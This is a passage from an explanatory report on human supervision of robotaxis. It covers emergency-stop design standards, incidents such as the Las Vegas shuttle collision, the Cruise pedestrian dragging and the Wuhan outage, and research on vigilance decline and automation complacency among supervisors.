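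An open car door does not obviously meet the last two requirements. Tesla advises first responders to block the door or hold it open so that the car doesn't return to autonomous mode. A proper emergency-stop button latches when someone presses it, so nobody has to hold it.

ISO 13850 also refers to the stop categories in IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the machine brakes in a controlled way, then cuts it once the machine has stopped. A category 2 stop brakes the same way but leaves the power on. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, so that a fault in the controls can't set a stopped machine moving again.

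A category 0 stop is difficult in a car because the car keeps rolling when its motor loses power, so it would need brakes that apply themselves. A controlled stop suits a car better, since it can limit skidding and keep the steering working while the car slows. Whoever buys or approves a stop control should ask which kind it is. A label like "Stop in Lane" describes where the car will end up, but not how it brakes or whether the software could drive off again.

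Stopping the movement is also different from shutting off the electricity. Leuze's *E-Stop*, a manufacturer's guide, distinguishes an emergency stop from an emergency power-off and notes that the drive may remain under voltage after a stop. A robotaxi needs both functions, because the person monitoring it needs the brakes, while a firefighter cutting into a wrecked car needs to know that its high-voltage cables are dead. Tesla provides a separate cable loop for crews to cut for this purpose.

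ISO treats the emergency stop as a complementary protective measure that must not replace other safeguards. In an earlier edition, ISO (1996) described it as a backup, for example in case something else fails. A stop button cannot replace the guard on a press because the guard protects a worker who is looking the other way. The button protects nobody until a person has noticed the danger and pressed it, and by then the danger has already begun. In a robotaxi, the corresponding safeguards are the ADS's own detection and braking, along with limits on where and how fast the car may drive, so giving the monitor a stop button does not justify weak software.

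ISO requires the stop function to be designed so that a person deciding whether to press the button does not have to consider the consequences. This is very hard to achieve on a road. A conveyor is nearly always safer when it stands still, but a car that stops on railway tracks or in a fast lane may be in more danger than before. Its supervisor therefore has to think about where the car will come to rest, and may have only a second or two to do so.

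Tesla avoids part of this problem in the Cybercab by letting the car pull over at high speed even after a passenger pulls the emergency lever. The software then decides whether the lane is a safe place to stop, so the passenger doesn't have to, but the passenger may have pulled the lever because the software was driving badly.

### Checking a stop control before relying on it

These principles and the arithmetic of stopping distance lead to some practical checks for both touchscreen buttons and door switches. A developer can do most of them in an afternoon with a car, a stopwatch and a few employees of different heights.

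The supervisor must be able to reach the control from a normal sitting position with the seat belt fastened. According to a guidance paper hosted by the European Commission, stop devices should be clearly visible and quickly accessible. The paper describes the familiar red button on a yellow background. These colours help a bystander looking for the button for the first time more than they help the supervisor, whose eyes should be on the road.

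A monitor should therefore be able to find and press the control without looking. The main weakness of a touchscreen is that the monitor has to look at it, because a finger can't feel where one button ends and the next begins, and the button may move or disappear when the display changes. At 25 mph, the car travels 11 metres during a one-second glance at the screen. A physical button on the door stays in one place, and a hand can rest beside it all day. Whatever the door button in Tesla's robotaxis did, it was better placed than the touchscreen button.

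The delay between the press and the start of braking also needs to be measured, because it lengthens the stopping distance just as a slow hand movement does. If the car stops only when a door opens, the latch has to release, the door has to move and a sensor has to register the movement before braking can begin. When the car is moving, air also tends to push an ordinary front-hinged door closed. A direct electrical signal can start the braking without waiting for the door to move.

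To limit accidental presses, ISO allows designers to surround a button with a protective shroud, and the European Commission's paper mentions stop devices on mobile machinery that are protected against unintended activation. The Cybercab's lever has two stages, so a light tug does not stop the car in traffic. However, a frightened rider who doesn't pull hard enough also gets no response. Most passengers will never have tried the full movement, while an employee can practise it until it is automatic.

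ISO warned in 1996 about confusing active stop devices with inactive ones, for instance when someone unplugs a portable control panel. A fleet can create the same confusion if a button stops some of its cars but does nothing in others that look identical. An employee who supervises a Model Y by day and drives another home every evening would be especially prone to this mistake. A distinctive button fitted only to cars where it works would prevent it.

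Finally, somebody has to test the control regularly, because a broken stop button looks like a working one. German train drivers test the automatic braking of their safety device before they take out a train. If a robotaxi's button fails at random about once in 1,000 days of use and the monitor tests it every morning, a failed button goes unnoticed for about half a day on average, so it is out of order 0.05% of the time. With a test every 90 days, the figure is 4.5%. The test should make the car brake, since a light on the screen may confirm only that the button itself works.

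The control should also keep working when the main software fails. A touchscreen that freezes with the rest of the system would be useless when the human monitor needs it. Tesla addresses a similar risk by telling Cybercab riders to use the mechanical lever if the car does not stop after a pull-over request.

### The Las Vegas shuttle

On 8 November 2017, a self-driving shuttle in downtown Las Vegas had a collision even though its emergency stop worked as intended. *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the case. The shuttle, built by the French company Navya and run on a short loop by the transport operator Keolis, had no steering wheel or pedals. It was carrying an attendant and seven passengers on the first day of public rides.

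A delivery truck was backing into an alley across the shuttle's path. The shuttle detected the truck at 45 metres and began to slow at 30 metres. It was about 3 metres away and moving at less than 1 mph when the attendant pressed an emergency stop button on the wall. The button switched off the motor, applied three types of brakes and turned on the hazard lights, but it made little difference at that speed.

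The truck kept coming. The attendant and passengers waved, and the attendant slapped the window. Eleven seconds after the shuttle stopped, the truck's front tyre struck it. The damage was minor and nobody was hurt.

The attendant needed a horn or a way to reverse, and the vehicle had both. A hand-held controller could steer the shuttle, sound the horn and apply the emergency brake, but it was in a closed compartment at one end of the cabin, and the attendant never took it out. He told investigators he had thought about switching to manual control but had very little time. The truck had covered roughly 3 metres in 11 seconds, so the shuttle would only have had to back away at about 0.3 metres per second, assuming the road behind it was clear.

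Keolis had told regulators that its trained drivers would always be in a position to take control if needed. The NTSB found that the attendant was not in such a position and listed this as a contributing cause. It said the main cause was the truck driver's actions and his expectation that the shuttle would stop farther away. Keolis later told its attendants to take the controller out at the start of each trip and keep it available.

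The new storage rule addressed only part of the problem. The attendant also said that manual mode was not meant for emergencies, which matched Keolis policy, so an attendant already holding the controller might still have hesitated to use it. A control offers much less protection than its design suggests unless its provider decides when supervisors may use it and lets them practise doing so.

The UPS incident in Austin also involved a reversing truck, but there the robotaxi was moving into the truck's path, so stopping it removed much of the danger. In Las Vegas, the shuttle had already stopped and the danger came from the truck, which a stop button could not affect because it stops only the supervised vehicle.

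### Dead man's controls

All of these controls require the supervisor to do something. A dead man's control instead stops the machine when the person lets go of it. The Las Vegas shuttle's controller worked this way in manual mode, applying the emergency brake when the attendant released the central button. Such a control protects against a supervisor who faints or falls asleep, which an emergency stop can't do.

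Railways discovered long ago that the main weakness of a control that must be held down is that someone can keep it pressed without being alert, by wedging it in place or just resting a heavy foot on it. Wikipedia's *Dead-man's vigilance device* explains that railways responded by requiring the driver to release the control briefly and press it again at timed intervals.

Peter et al. describe the German version, called Sifa, in which the driver holds down a pedal or button for up to 30 seconds and then lets go for a moment. If the driver doesn't let go, a lamp lights up at 30 seconds, a horn also sounds at 32.5 seconds, and the train stops automatically at 35. Letting go for more than 5 seconds also triggers the emergency brake. The system can therefore detect a driver who has slumped either away from the pedal or onto it.

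But it doesn't reliably detect a driver who is barely awake. The laboratory and field study *Neurophysiological Vigilance Indicators and Operational Analysis of a Train Vigilance Monitoring Device* (Fruhstorfer, Langanke and colleagues, 1977) found that engine drivers fell into a spontaneous rhythm of operating the device, which they could keep up correctly even when their vigilance was low. The study is old, but the finding is easy to believe, since people can tap a foot for hours while thinking about something else. After serious accidents in which drivers had fallen asleep while the pedal still registered as active, East Germany's railway introduced a version with light signals at random times, which the driver had to acknowledge. Random timing makes it harder to respond by rhythm alone, but a driver can still notice a lamp in the cab without watching the track.

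The intervals are also far too long for road traffic. In 35 seconds, a car travels about 390 metres at 25 mph and about a kilometre at 65 mph. A much shorter cycle would keep a robotaxi monitor busy with the pedal instead of the road. So a dead man's control offers reasonable protection against an incapacitated supervisor but hardly any against a daydreaming one.

Rail Engineer reports that investigators of the 2016 Croydon tram derailment in London, which killed seven people, concluded that the driver had probably lost awareness, perhaps in a brief sleep. They recommended technology to monitor the driver's alertness and to brake automatically when a tram is going too fast. The automatic brake is the stronger measure because it works whatever state the driver is in.

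For a monitor who already keeps a hand on a control, one compromise is the three-position switch that people often hold when they work close to an industrial robot. The robot moves only while they keep the switch in the middle position. It stops if they let go or squeeze hard, so the switch works whether a person goes limp or clenches in fright. In a robotaxi it would cause some needless stops, because a monitor's grip will sometimes slip over a long shift, and holding the switch for hours would be tiring.

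### Is a stop-only monitor good enough?

There is a reasonable case for giving a monitor only a stop button. People respond faster when they have only one possible response, and a monitor with a button doesn't have to choose between braking and steering. The monitor also can't swerve the car into the next lane. On slow city streets, the car needs little room to stop, and a stopped car is usually an inconvenience rather than a danger. Jalopnik is scornful of the arrangement but accepts that a car with such a monitor is safer than one without a monitor.

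Electrek counters that a supervisor in the driver's seat has more ways to correct an error than one with a kill switch, and that Tesla moved its employees to the passenger seat purely for appearances. Tesla's motive is hard to establish from outside, but the safety argument is sound. A safety driver also has a simple stop control, the brake pedal, which most drivers can find without looking. Companies worried about panicky steering can train safety drivers to brake first and steer only when braking won't be enough.

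The stop-only arrangement could still be safer if people with a wheel often steered when they should have braked. A simulator study could test this by giving the same hazards to one group with a wheel and pedals and another with only a stop button, then counting the collisions. Until someone shows this effect, a developer whose car has a steering wheel should assume that the supervisor is more useful behind it.

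A Cybercab has no steering wheel, but a stop button is not the only alternative. The Las Vegas shuttle had no wheel either, and its attendant could steer it with a hand-held controller. That shuttle was limited to 16 mph, and steering this way at 40 mph would be much harder. A developer could still use a hand-held controller for the first slow tests of a vehicle without a wheel, and move to a stop button only on roads where stopping in the lane is nearly always adequate.

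## When stopping the vehicle creates a danger

Other vehicles can hit a stopped car, and the braking can hurt the people inside. An abrupt stop in the lane takes the shortest distance, but it throws the occupants forward and gives the driver behind the least room to stop. A controlled stop in the lane, with moderate braking, reduces both risks, but other vehicles may still hit the stationary car, and it may block a junction, a railway crossing or an ambulance. A stop at the roadside clears the lane, but the car has to keep driving to get there, perhaps with the software that has just gone wrong.

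### Injuries inside the vehicle

Hard braking has injured people whose job is to supervise the car. In 2026 the news site TechCrunch reported on injury records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency for safety at work. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* counts at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025 among test drivers at Waymo and at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. According to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, 11 of the injuries came from Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, in 2025. One driver in Phoenix was unable to work for more than 150 days after unexplained braking.

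Calculating a rate from these counts requires knowing how many hours the staff drove, and Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* notes that OSHA's narrow reporting rules leave the data incomplete. The causes are more informative. Cars often braked for debris that did not exist, and Zoox contractors described software that sometimes shut down and stopped the car abruptly. In these cases the automation braked, not the supervisor. A stop button that brakes equally hard would affect riders the same way, though the supervisor would know the stop was coming.

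A sudden stop can hurt passengers even at low speed. On 20 February 2020, a shuttle built by the French company EasyMile braked suddenly at 7.1 mph in Columbus, Ohio, and a passenger fell from her seat. Inside Unmanned Systems reports that a safety operator was on board and that the passenger sought medical attention. Smart Columbus (2020), the city programme behind the service, traced the stop to a slight deviation in the steering. EasyMile called the stop "the safest response" in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive (2020).

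The hard stop is difficult to justify without knowing what was in front of the shuttle. From 7.1 mph, braking at an assumed 5 m/s² takes 1 metre and braking at 2 m/s² takes 2.5 metres, so the hard stop saved about 1.5 metres. That distance matters if someone was standing just ahead. Otherwise the gentler stop is safer for everybody, unless the steering fault was about to get much worse.

NHTSA suspended passenger service on 16 EasyMile shuttles in 10 states (Insurance Journal, 2020). Its conditions for resuming service included seat belts and better instructions for passengers. Smart Columbus said its own adjustments would make sudden stops rarer but not eliminate them, so seat belts are the more dependable remedy.

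### The vehicle behind

How hard the car brakes also decides whether the driver behind can avoid it. Suppose both vehicles travel at the same speed, the robotaxi brakes at a rate a, and the follower reacts t seconds later and brakes at a higher rate b. While both are still moving, the gap between them shrinks by at most

(a × t²/2) × b/(b − a)

If a robotaxi brakes gently at 3 m/s², and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², the gap between them shrinks by 5.9 metres. At 40 mph, a driver following one second behind starts with a gap of 17.9 metres, so the vehicles stay well apart. If the robotaxi also brakes at 7 m/s², the same driver hits it at about 23 mph. But the robotaxi needs 53 metres to stop gently and only 23 to stop hard, so the supervisor can avoid this collision by braking gently only if the road ahead is clear for the extra 30 metres.

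NHTSA opened an investigation of Zoox in 2024 after two motorcyclists rode into the back of Zoox cars that had braked suddenly, according to The Washington Times (2024). That August, Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, recalled 1,194 of its systems because the software could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind. *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024), a copy of the recall record, lists an increased crash risk as the consequence. A safety driver can check the mirror before deciding how hard to brake, which a human monitor with only a stop button can't do.

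### Standing in traffic

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on the roads of Wuhan, in central China. Police reported no injuries, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. However, Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* mentions videos in which other vehicles had run into the back of some of the robotaxis.

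The doors still opened, but Courthouse News' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* describes passengers in the middle lane of a ring road who were afraid to get out because vehicles were passing on both sides. In another car, a rider saw a message on the screen to expect staff in five minutes. When nobody came, the rider pressed the SOS button, heard that help was on its way, and eventually left on foot.

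Wang interviewed a passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped on an elevated stretch of ring road. His 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. The car pulled off the main carriageway only after the SOS system responded, so it could evidently still drive and could perhaps have left the lane much sooner. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's servers than suffered a fault in their driving software, and that they should ideally have pulled over. A July commentary, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), likewise blames a lost connection for the cars stopping where they were.

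The longer a car stands in the lane, the greater the danger, because each approaching driver has to notice it. As an invented example, suppose a driver approaches every five seconds and one in 10,000 notices too late. The chance of a collision is about 1.2% after ten minutes and about 13% after two hours. In practice, a queue may form and slow the traffic, which makes a serious crash less likely but blocks the road for everyone else.

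A stopped vehicle can also endanger people who need emergency help. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas will require licences and emergency response plans after robotaxis blocked first responders. A supervisor choosing where to stop a car cannot know whether an ambulance will need that lane minutes later, so somebody has to be able to move the car promptly wherever it stops.

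In August 2025, a Tesla robotaxi on a ride with the investment firm Ark Invest in Austin failed to complete a left turn and got stuck in traffic. To move the car, the safety monitor had to take a risk by getting out of the front passenger seat and walking round to the driver's seat. Electrek noted that Ark's video cuts the walk, so viewers can't tell how long it took or how close the traffic came. In the United States, the front passenger's door normally faces the kerb and the driver's door faces the traffic, so a monitor who gets out safely still has to get back in on the more dangerous side.

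### Pulling over after a collision

What happened in Wuhan is a good reason to send a troubled car to the roadside, but a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows that a car should sometimes stay where it is. A human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which struck her at 18.6 mph and ran over her. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses the reports of an investigation commissioned by Cruise to reconstruct what happened next. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged the woman, who was underneath it, roughly 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph.

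Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software had classified the collision as a side impact, so it started to pull the car over instead of keeping it still. The car stopped because a wheel was slipping, not because it had detected a person. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but by then the car was moving.

A ten-second wait would have let remote assistance staff intervene. Koopman suspects that Cruise may have designed the car to clear the lane quickly because the public had criticised earlier strandings. He argues that after a detected collision, a brief wait for remote assistance is justified even if it holds up traffic. The comparison with Wuhan supports his argument, since stopping in a lane for ten seconds adds little risk on a 25 mph street, while moving a car with someone under it can be catastrophic.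 The car should pull over on its own only if it has not hit anything.

Koopman also believes that a supervisor on board could have prevented the dragging. This seems right if the supervisor was a safety driver. The Nissan hit the pedestrian in plain view, 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. Even a driver who took 2.5 seconds to respond would have been braking before the second impact, and could then have kept a foot on the brake. A monitor's stop button would have prevented the dragging only if it kept the car stopped after being pressed.

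Cruise estimated that its software could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury in this way once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Few supervisors will ever face such a case, so they need to know in advance how to respond.

### Stop, slow, steer or leave alone

The cases suggest the following rule. It assumes that the supervisor is in the car and can see the road ahead.

| What the supervisor sees | What to do |
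|---|---|
| The car is about to hit someone or something | Brake hard in the lane; steer as well if there is a wheel and the space beside the car is free |
| The car is leaving its lane or turning into the wrong one | Steer back if the lane is free; without a wheel, stop |
| Something doubtful ahead, with room to spare | Slow gently and keep watching |
| The car can no longer stop short of railway tracks or a junction | Let it clear them if the way out is free, then stop |
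| The car hesitates or takes a clumsy route, but endangers nobody | Leave it alone, or ask it to pull over |
| The car has hit something, or may have | Stop and keep it still |

Hard braking is the first choice when a collision is likely, because a bruised passenger or a dented bumper is usually a smaller harm than a struck pedestrian. When a collision is less certain, responding early lets the supervisor brake gently, which also makes needless interventions less harmful. A test programme that tells its supervisors to act at the first doubt should therefore give them a way to slow the car gently, or it will cause injuries like those that Waymo's and Zoox's test drivers suffered. For a supervisor who has no pedals, a second button that slows the car moderately would be enough.

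Railway crossings need some planning because the right action changes within a few metres. Suppose a car travelling at 25 mph needs 20 metres to stop, including a one-second response, and the tracks begin 15 metres ahead. Pressing the button would leave the front of the car 5 metres into the crossing. If the crossing is 10 metres deep and the car is 5 metres long, driving on would get it clear in 2.7 seconds. The supervisor should let the car continue unless a train will arrive before then or traffic blocks the far side. Supervisors will not work this out on the spot, so the developer should mark the last safe stopping point for each crossing on the route and have supervisors practise with it.

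### Moving the vehicle and authorising a restart

After a collision, the car should not move until a person has located everyone involved, including anyone underneath it. An on-board operator can get out and look if traffic allows. In San Francisco, emergency crews arrived about eight minutes after the crash and used the car's communication link to ask Cruise's remote staff to keep it still. A bystander had called the emergency crews, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise ever did. Whoever supervises the car should call the emergency services as soon as an injury seems possible, and from then on the crew at the scene should decide when the car moves.

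If the car has hit nothing but is in the way, the priority is to move it. A safety driver can do this in seconds. A monitor should change seats only where both doors open onto a safe place. On a fast road, or in a turning lane with traffic on each side, the monitor should stay belted in with the hazard lights on until a roadside crew arrives or, if the company allows remote driving, remote staff move the car. Cruise's field staff took 10 to 15 minutes to arrive after the San Francisco crash. That wait is tolerable on a quiet street but a long time in the middle lane of a ring road. A developer should time its own crews before opening a route and keep its cars off roads that the crews can't reach soon enough.

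Releasing a stop button should not set the car moving again, just as resetting an industrial emergency stop does not restart the machine. A person should have to give separate permission to drive, after finding out why the car stopped and checking the space around it. If the software caused the problem, a person should drive the car past that spot, since the automation may well repeat the error. Remote staff who have lost the video link shouldn't be able to give permission. According to 凤凰网, a draft Chinese national standard completed in June 2026 would require the automated driving system to handle the situation by itself when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails.

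After a serious incident, the operator also has to decide whether the rest of the fleet should keep driving. Cruise left its driverless cars on the road after the dragging. California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, and two days later the company paused its whole driverless fleet. It then installed the corrected software in its supervised test cars first, which was sensible because someone on board could catch a mistake in the correction.

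In Wuhan, the service was down for about four months. China also stopped issuing new robotaxi permits, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg (*China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, The Straits Times). San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (2026) reports that permits were available again by late July. In August riders could again hail Apollo Go cars in some outer districts, but FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported in September that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed. The quieter roads there reduce the harm another mass stop would do, but not its likelihood. Without Baidu's explanation, nobody outside the company can tell whether a lost connection would again leave its cars stopped in the lane.

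## How long a person can watch automation reliably

A supervisor must notice a problem before choosing whether to brake, steer or wait. People notice problems most reliably at the start of a watch and usually miss more within half an hour, even if they are well trained and motivated.

### Mackworth's clock

Psychologists began to study this problem because British radar observers were missing German submarines in the Second World War. The observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching their screens for blips from U-boats. The longer they watched, the more blips they missed, despite extensive training and an obvious motive to do well. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter on tank crews' attention.

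Mackworth devised a simpler version of the task, which he described in 1948. A pointer moved round a blank clock face in regular steps, and at irregular intervals it jumped twice the usual distance. Participants watched for two hours and pressed a key whenever they saw a double jump. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly until the end. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

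Later experimenters found the same pattern in many other tasks. The decline is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. In especially demanding tasks, it can begin within the first few minutes. People also miss signals before any decline begins. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces curves from three laboratories in which detection rates started between about 67% and 85% and ended between just over 50% and about 75%.

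Mackworth reduced or removed the decline in vigilance by interrupting people with a telephone call, giving them a half-hour break or telling them how well they were doing. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. Reminding supervisors to concentrate after they miss an error will therefore probably not help.

### Failing to notice and hesitating to act

A supervisor who lets an error pass may have missed it, or may have noticed something odd and decided it didn't justify stopping the car. Researchers use signal detection theory to separate these cases, counting false alarms as well as correct detections.

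The theory assumes that every event leaves an impression of some strength. For ordinary events, the strength varies around 0, and for real signals it varies around a higher value, d′, which measures the person's sensitivity. The person responds only when an impression is stronger than a threshold k, called the criterion. If both sets of impressions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, then

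share of signals detected = Φ(d′ − k)

share of ordinary events wrongly reported = Φ(−k)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The table uses invented values to show how the same drop in detection can come about in different ways.

| State of the watcher | Signals detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh, with d′ = 3 and k = 2 | 84% | 2.3% |
| Less sensitive, with d′ = 2.5 | 69% | 2.3% |
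| More reluctant to respond, with k = 2.5 | 69% | 0.6% |
| As good as when fresh, but watching only 82% of the time | 69% | 1.9% |

Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about which of these changes causes the decrement. That year Broadbent and Gregory found that watchers became more reluctant to respond, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that they became less sensitive. The National Academies chapter attributes much of the decline to reluctance and limits true losses of sensitivity to extremely demanding tasks with signals that are hard to tell from everything else. According to the 2025 review, too, sensitivity may fall less often than experimenters have reported. Someone who daydreams for part of a watch gives fewer responses of every kind, which looks statistically like a mix of lower sensitivity and greater reluctance.

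Some reluctance may even be sensible. People who begin a watch expecting plenty of signals learn that there are few, and adjust.

If a supervisor makes fewer needless interventions (false alarms) as a shift goes on, with the same software on the same streets, they may have become more reluctant to act or stopped watching for part of the time. In either case they will also miss more real errors, though a manager may mistake the change for growing skill. A company can address reluctance by making clear that it won't penalise needless stops. That won't help a supervisor who is no longer looking, for whom alerts are more promising.

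### Worn out or bored

Psychologists have two main explanations for why detection declines. One is that watching is hard work that uses up mental resources faster than they recover. The other is that too little happens to hold a person's attention, so it drifts to other thoughts. Giving the watcher more to do should worsen the decline under the first explanation and reduce it under the second.

| | Depleted resources | Underload and mind-wandering |
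|---|---|---|
| If there is more to inspect | Detection gets worse | Detection improves, up to a point |
| How the watcher feels | Strained | Bored and disengaged |
| What should help | Less to inspect, or rest | More to do that is relevant to the task |

The difference is slightly less clear than this table suggests. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) reviews studies of drivers supervising partial automation and favours the underload explanation. But it also describes passive fatigue, in which a dull task drains attention because staying focused on it takes effort, so a person can be bored and fatigued at the same time.

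### Forty minutes in a simulated car

In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), by Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, participants supervised a simulated automated vehicle for 40 minutes. They pressed a button on the steering wheel when they saw a vehicle stopped unsafely at an intersection, a hazard that the automated vehicle could not detect. The 22 young adults detected 30% fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning, according to *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. They also tended to react more slowly as the drive went on, and they described the monitoring as difficult and stressful.

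The same researchers then tested the two explanations with 60 licensed drivers, mostly students with an average age of about 20. The simulated car drove at 60 mph along a straight road in fog, passing a stopped vehicle every two seconds in one version and every four seconds in another. About one in 19 of the stopped vehicles stuck out 38 centimetres into the lane. The vehicles alternated between the left and right sides of the road for some participants and appeared on a random side for others.

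Participants did worse when they had more vehicles to inspect and when they couldn't predict which side to watch, as the depletion explanation predicts. Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) reports that accuracy fell by 7% to 21% over the drive and was at best about 88% even in the first ten minutes. Most of the decline came between the first and second ten minutes. False alarms also became rarer, but the researchers calculated that participants had become less able to distinguish hazards as well as more reluctant to report them.

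Small declines like these have a large effect on safety because safety depends on the share of hazards that the supervisor misses. If detection falls from 88% to 81%, the share missed rises from 12% to 19%, so the supervisor misses nearly 60% more hazards.

The experiment is weaker evidence against underload, because even the easier task kept participants busy, with 15 vehicles to judge every minute. If watching depletes mental resources, the decline should also have been steeper in the busier conditions. It was, but the difference was not statistically significant.

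McWilliams and Ward report that drivers on quiet highways often rate their workload lower after a drive with partial automation than after driving manually. These drivers also feel less engaged and say their minds wandered more. This fits underload, whereas Greenlee's participants reported a high workload and growing distress.

Both explanations are probably right, but for different roads. A supervisor in a busy city has to keep checking pedestrians, cyclists and junctions, and may tire from the effort. A supervisor in a truck on an empty interstate has almost nothing to check. Developers should be wary of using the same remedy in both settings, since an extra task that keeps the truck's supervisor awake could distract the one in the city.

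### Eyes on the road and hands on the wheel

A supervisor can also watch the road attentively and still not act. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested this in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), on a track in Sweden with 106 Volvo Cars employees, none of whom worked as test drivers or developed automation. Each sat behind the wheel of a Volvo that steered itself and kept its distance from a car ahead, mostly at 70 km/h. After the Volvo had driven nearly faultlessly for 30 minutes, the car ahead swerved to reveal a car-shaped balloon or a filled garbage bag in the lane, about three seconds before the Volvo would reach it. Participants could also have glimpsed the obstacle from a bend, 14 seconds before reaching it.

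In the first experiment, 30 people received only general instructions to supervise the car, and no warnings if they looked away. More than a third looked away from the road or closed their eyes for over eight seconds at a time, and one person's longest lapse lasted almost 40 seconds. Another participant was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The researchers had set the Volvo to brake by itself in this experiment. Only six people steered to avoid the obstacle, and one of them began steering before the car braked.

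In the second experiment, 16 people read a two-page manual about their duty to supervise, and the Volvo warned them when they looked away too long. Very long glances disappeared. But when the car drifted into the next lane after 15 minutes, six of the 16 did not correct it. Fifteen minutes later, with no automatic braking, five drove into the garbage bag. All five had been looking ahead for the last five seconds before they hit it, but none had their hands on the wheel.

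The third experiment added half an hour of training, in which the 60 participants learned that the car would not detect some obstacles. Half of them also received reminders to keep their hands on the wheel. Nine of these 30 crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who received no reminders. Seven of the nine were holding the wheel. Across the second and third experiments, 21 of 76 people (28%) crashed.

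Many of the drivers who crashed had expected the car to deal with the obstacle, and realised too late that it wouldn't. Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 among those who avoided the obstacle. However, they gave these ratings afterwards, and someone who has just hit a garbage bag may prefer to blame their trust in the car rather than their own slow reactions. Looking away also mattered. In the third experiment, 38% of those who crashed glanced away in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of the others.

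The setting also made it easier not to act. Two researchers rode in the car, one as a backup safety driver, there was no other traffic, and some participants reasoned that hitting a soft target in a controlled test wasn't dangerous. The 28% is therefore not an estimate of how often people would crash on a public road. The researchers also didn't compare different watch lengths, so 30 minutes is not a measured limit on attention. The result does show that a developer can't treat open eyes and a hand on the wheel as proof that the supervisor will step in.

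A more recent simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, fits this account. Drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later with the automation on than when driving manually, and had a smaller time margin left. The researchers found one difference in how soon drivers first looked at a pedestrian, but they suspect it arose by chance. The delay therefore seems to come more from deciding to act than from looking.

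### Complacency and the ironies of automation

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less because it has usually worked. It is easy to confuse with the vigilance decrement, but a break doesn't cure it, because a rested supervisor still remembers that the car has stopped at every red light for a month.

Google encountered complacency early, in 2012, when it let employees use its highway automation on their commutes. It told them to pay attention the whole time and warned them that cameras would record them. One of them still turned round to search the back seat for a laptop while the car was travelling at 65 mph. The employees knew the technology was at an early stage, so ignorance is not a good explanation for their behaviour. Google then gave up on sharing the driving between the car and an attentive human, and set out to build cars that needed no driver.

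A field trial published in 2021 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, suggests that inattention can increase over weeks. Twenty volunteers borrowed cars with driver assistance for a month, and ten of them had a Volvo whose system could steer as well as control speed. With this system on, those ten were more than twice as likely to seem disengaged at the end of the month as at the beginning, for instance by using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. Ten people are too few for a reliable estimate, and they had borrowed the cars rather than bought them. Still, the result suggests that testing supervisors only in their first week may miss later disengagement.

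Trust can also fall when a car makes obvious mistakes. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, a Tesla owner describes the car braking from 80 to about 40 mph on an interstate for no apparent reason. The owner then didn't use the system for about a month. But an owner learns little from unnecessary braking about the opposite failure, in which the car doesn't brake for something real. Even the participants in Victor's second experiment, who had felt the car drift out of its lane, were not reliably ready for a garbage bag 15 minutes later.

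In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial process control, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people to handle the rest, including whatever happens when the automation fails. These are often the hardest tasks in the plant. The people who do them no longer run the plant day to day, so when they need to take over, they are out of practice and less aware of its current state.

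Drawing on Mackworth's work, Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. If an alarm is used instead, someone still has to notice when it stops working.

This loss of practice is one reason a supervisor's catch rate can fall as the software improves. A safety driver may spend months watching software handle left turns across traffic, then have to take over in the middle of one that has gone wrong. Someone who had driven every turn would find this easier.

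### One dangerous error in 500 hours

If a robotaxi averages 20 mph and makes one dangerous error every 10,000 miles, its supervisors watch for an average of 500 hours between dangerous errors. For someone who watches 30 hours a week, that is almost 17 weeks.

If the errors occur at random, the chance that a supervisor sees none in h hours is

e^(−h/500)

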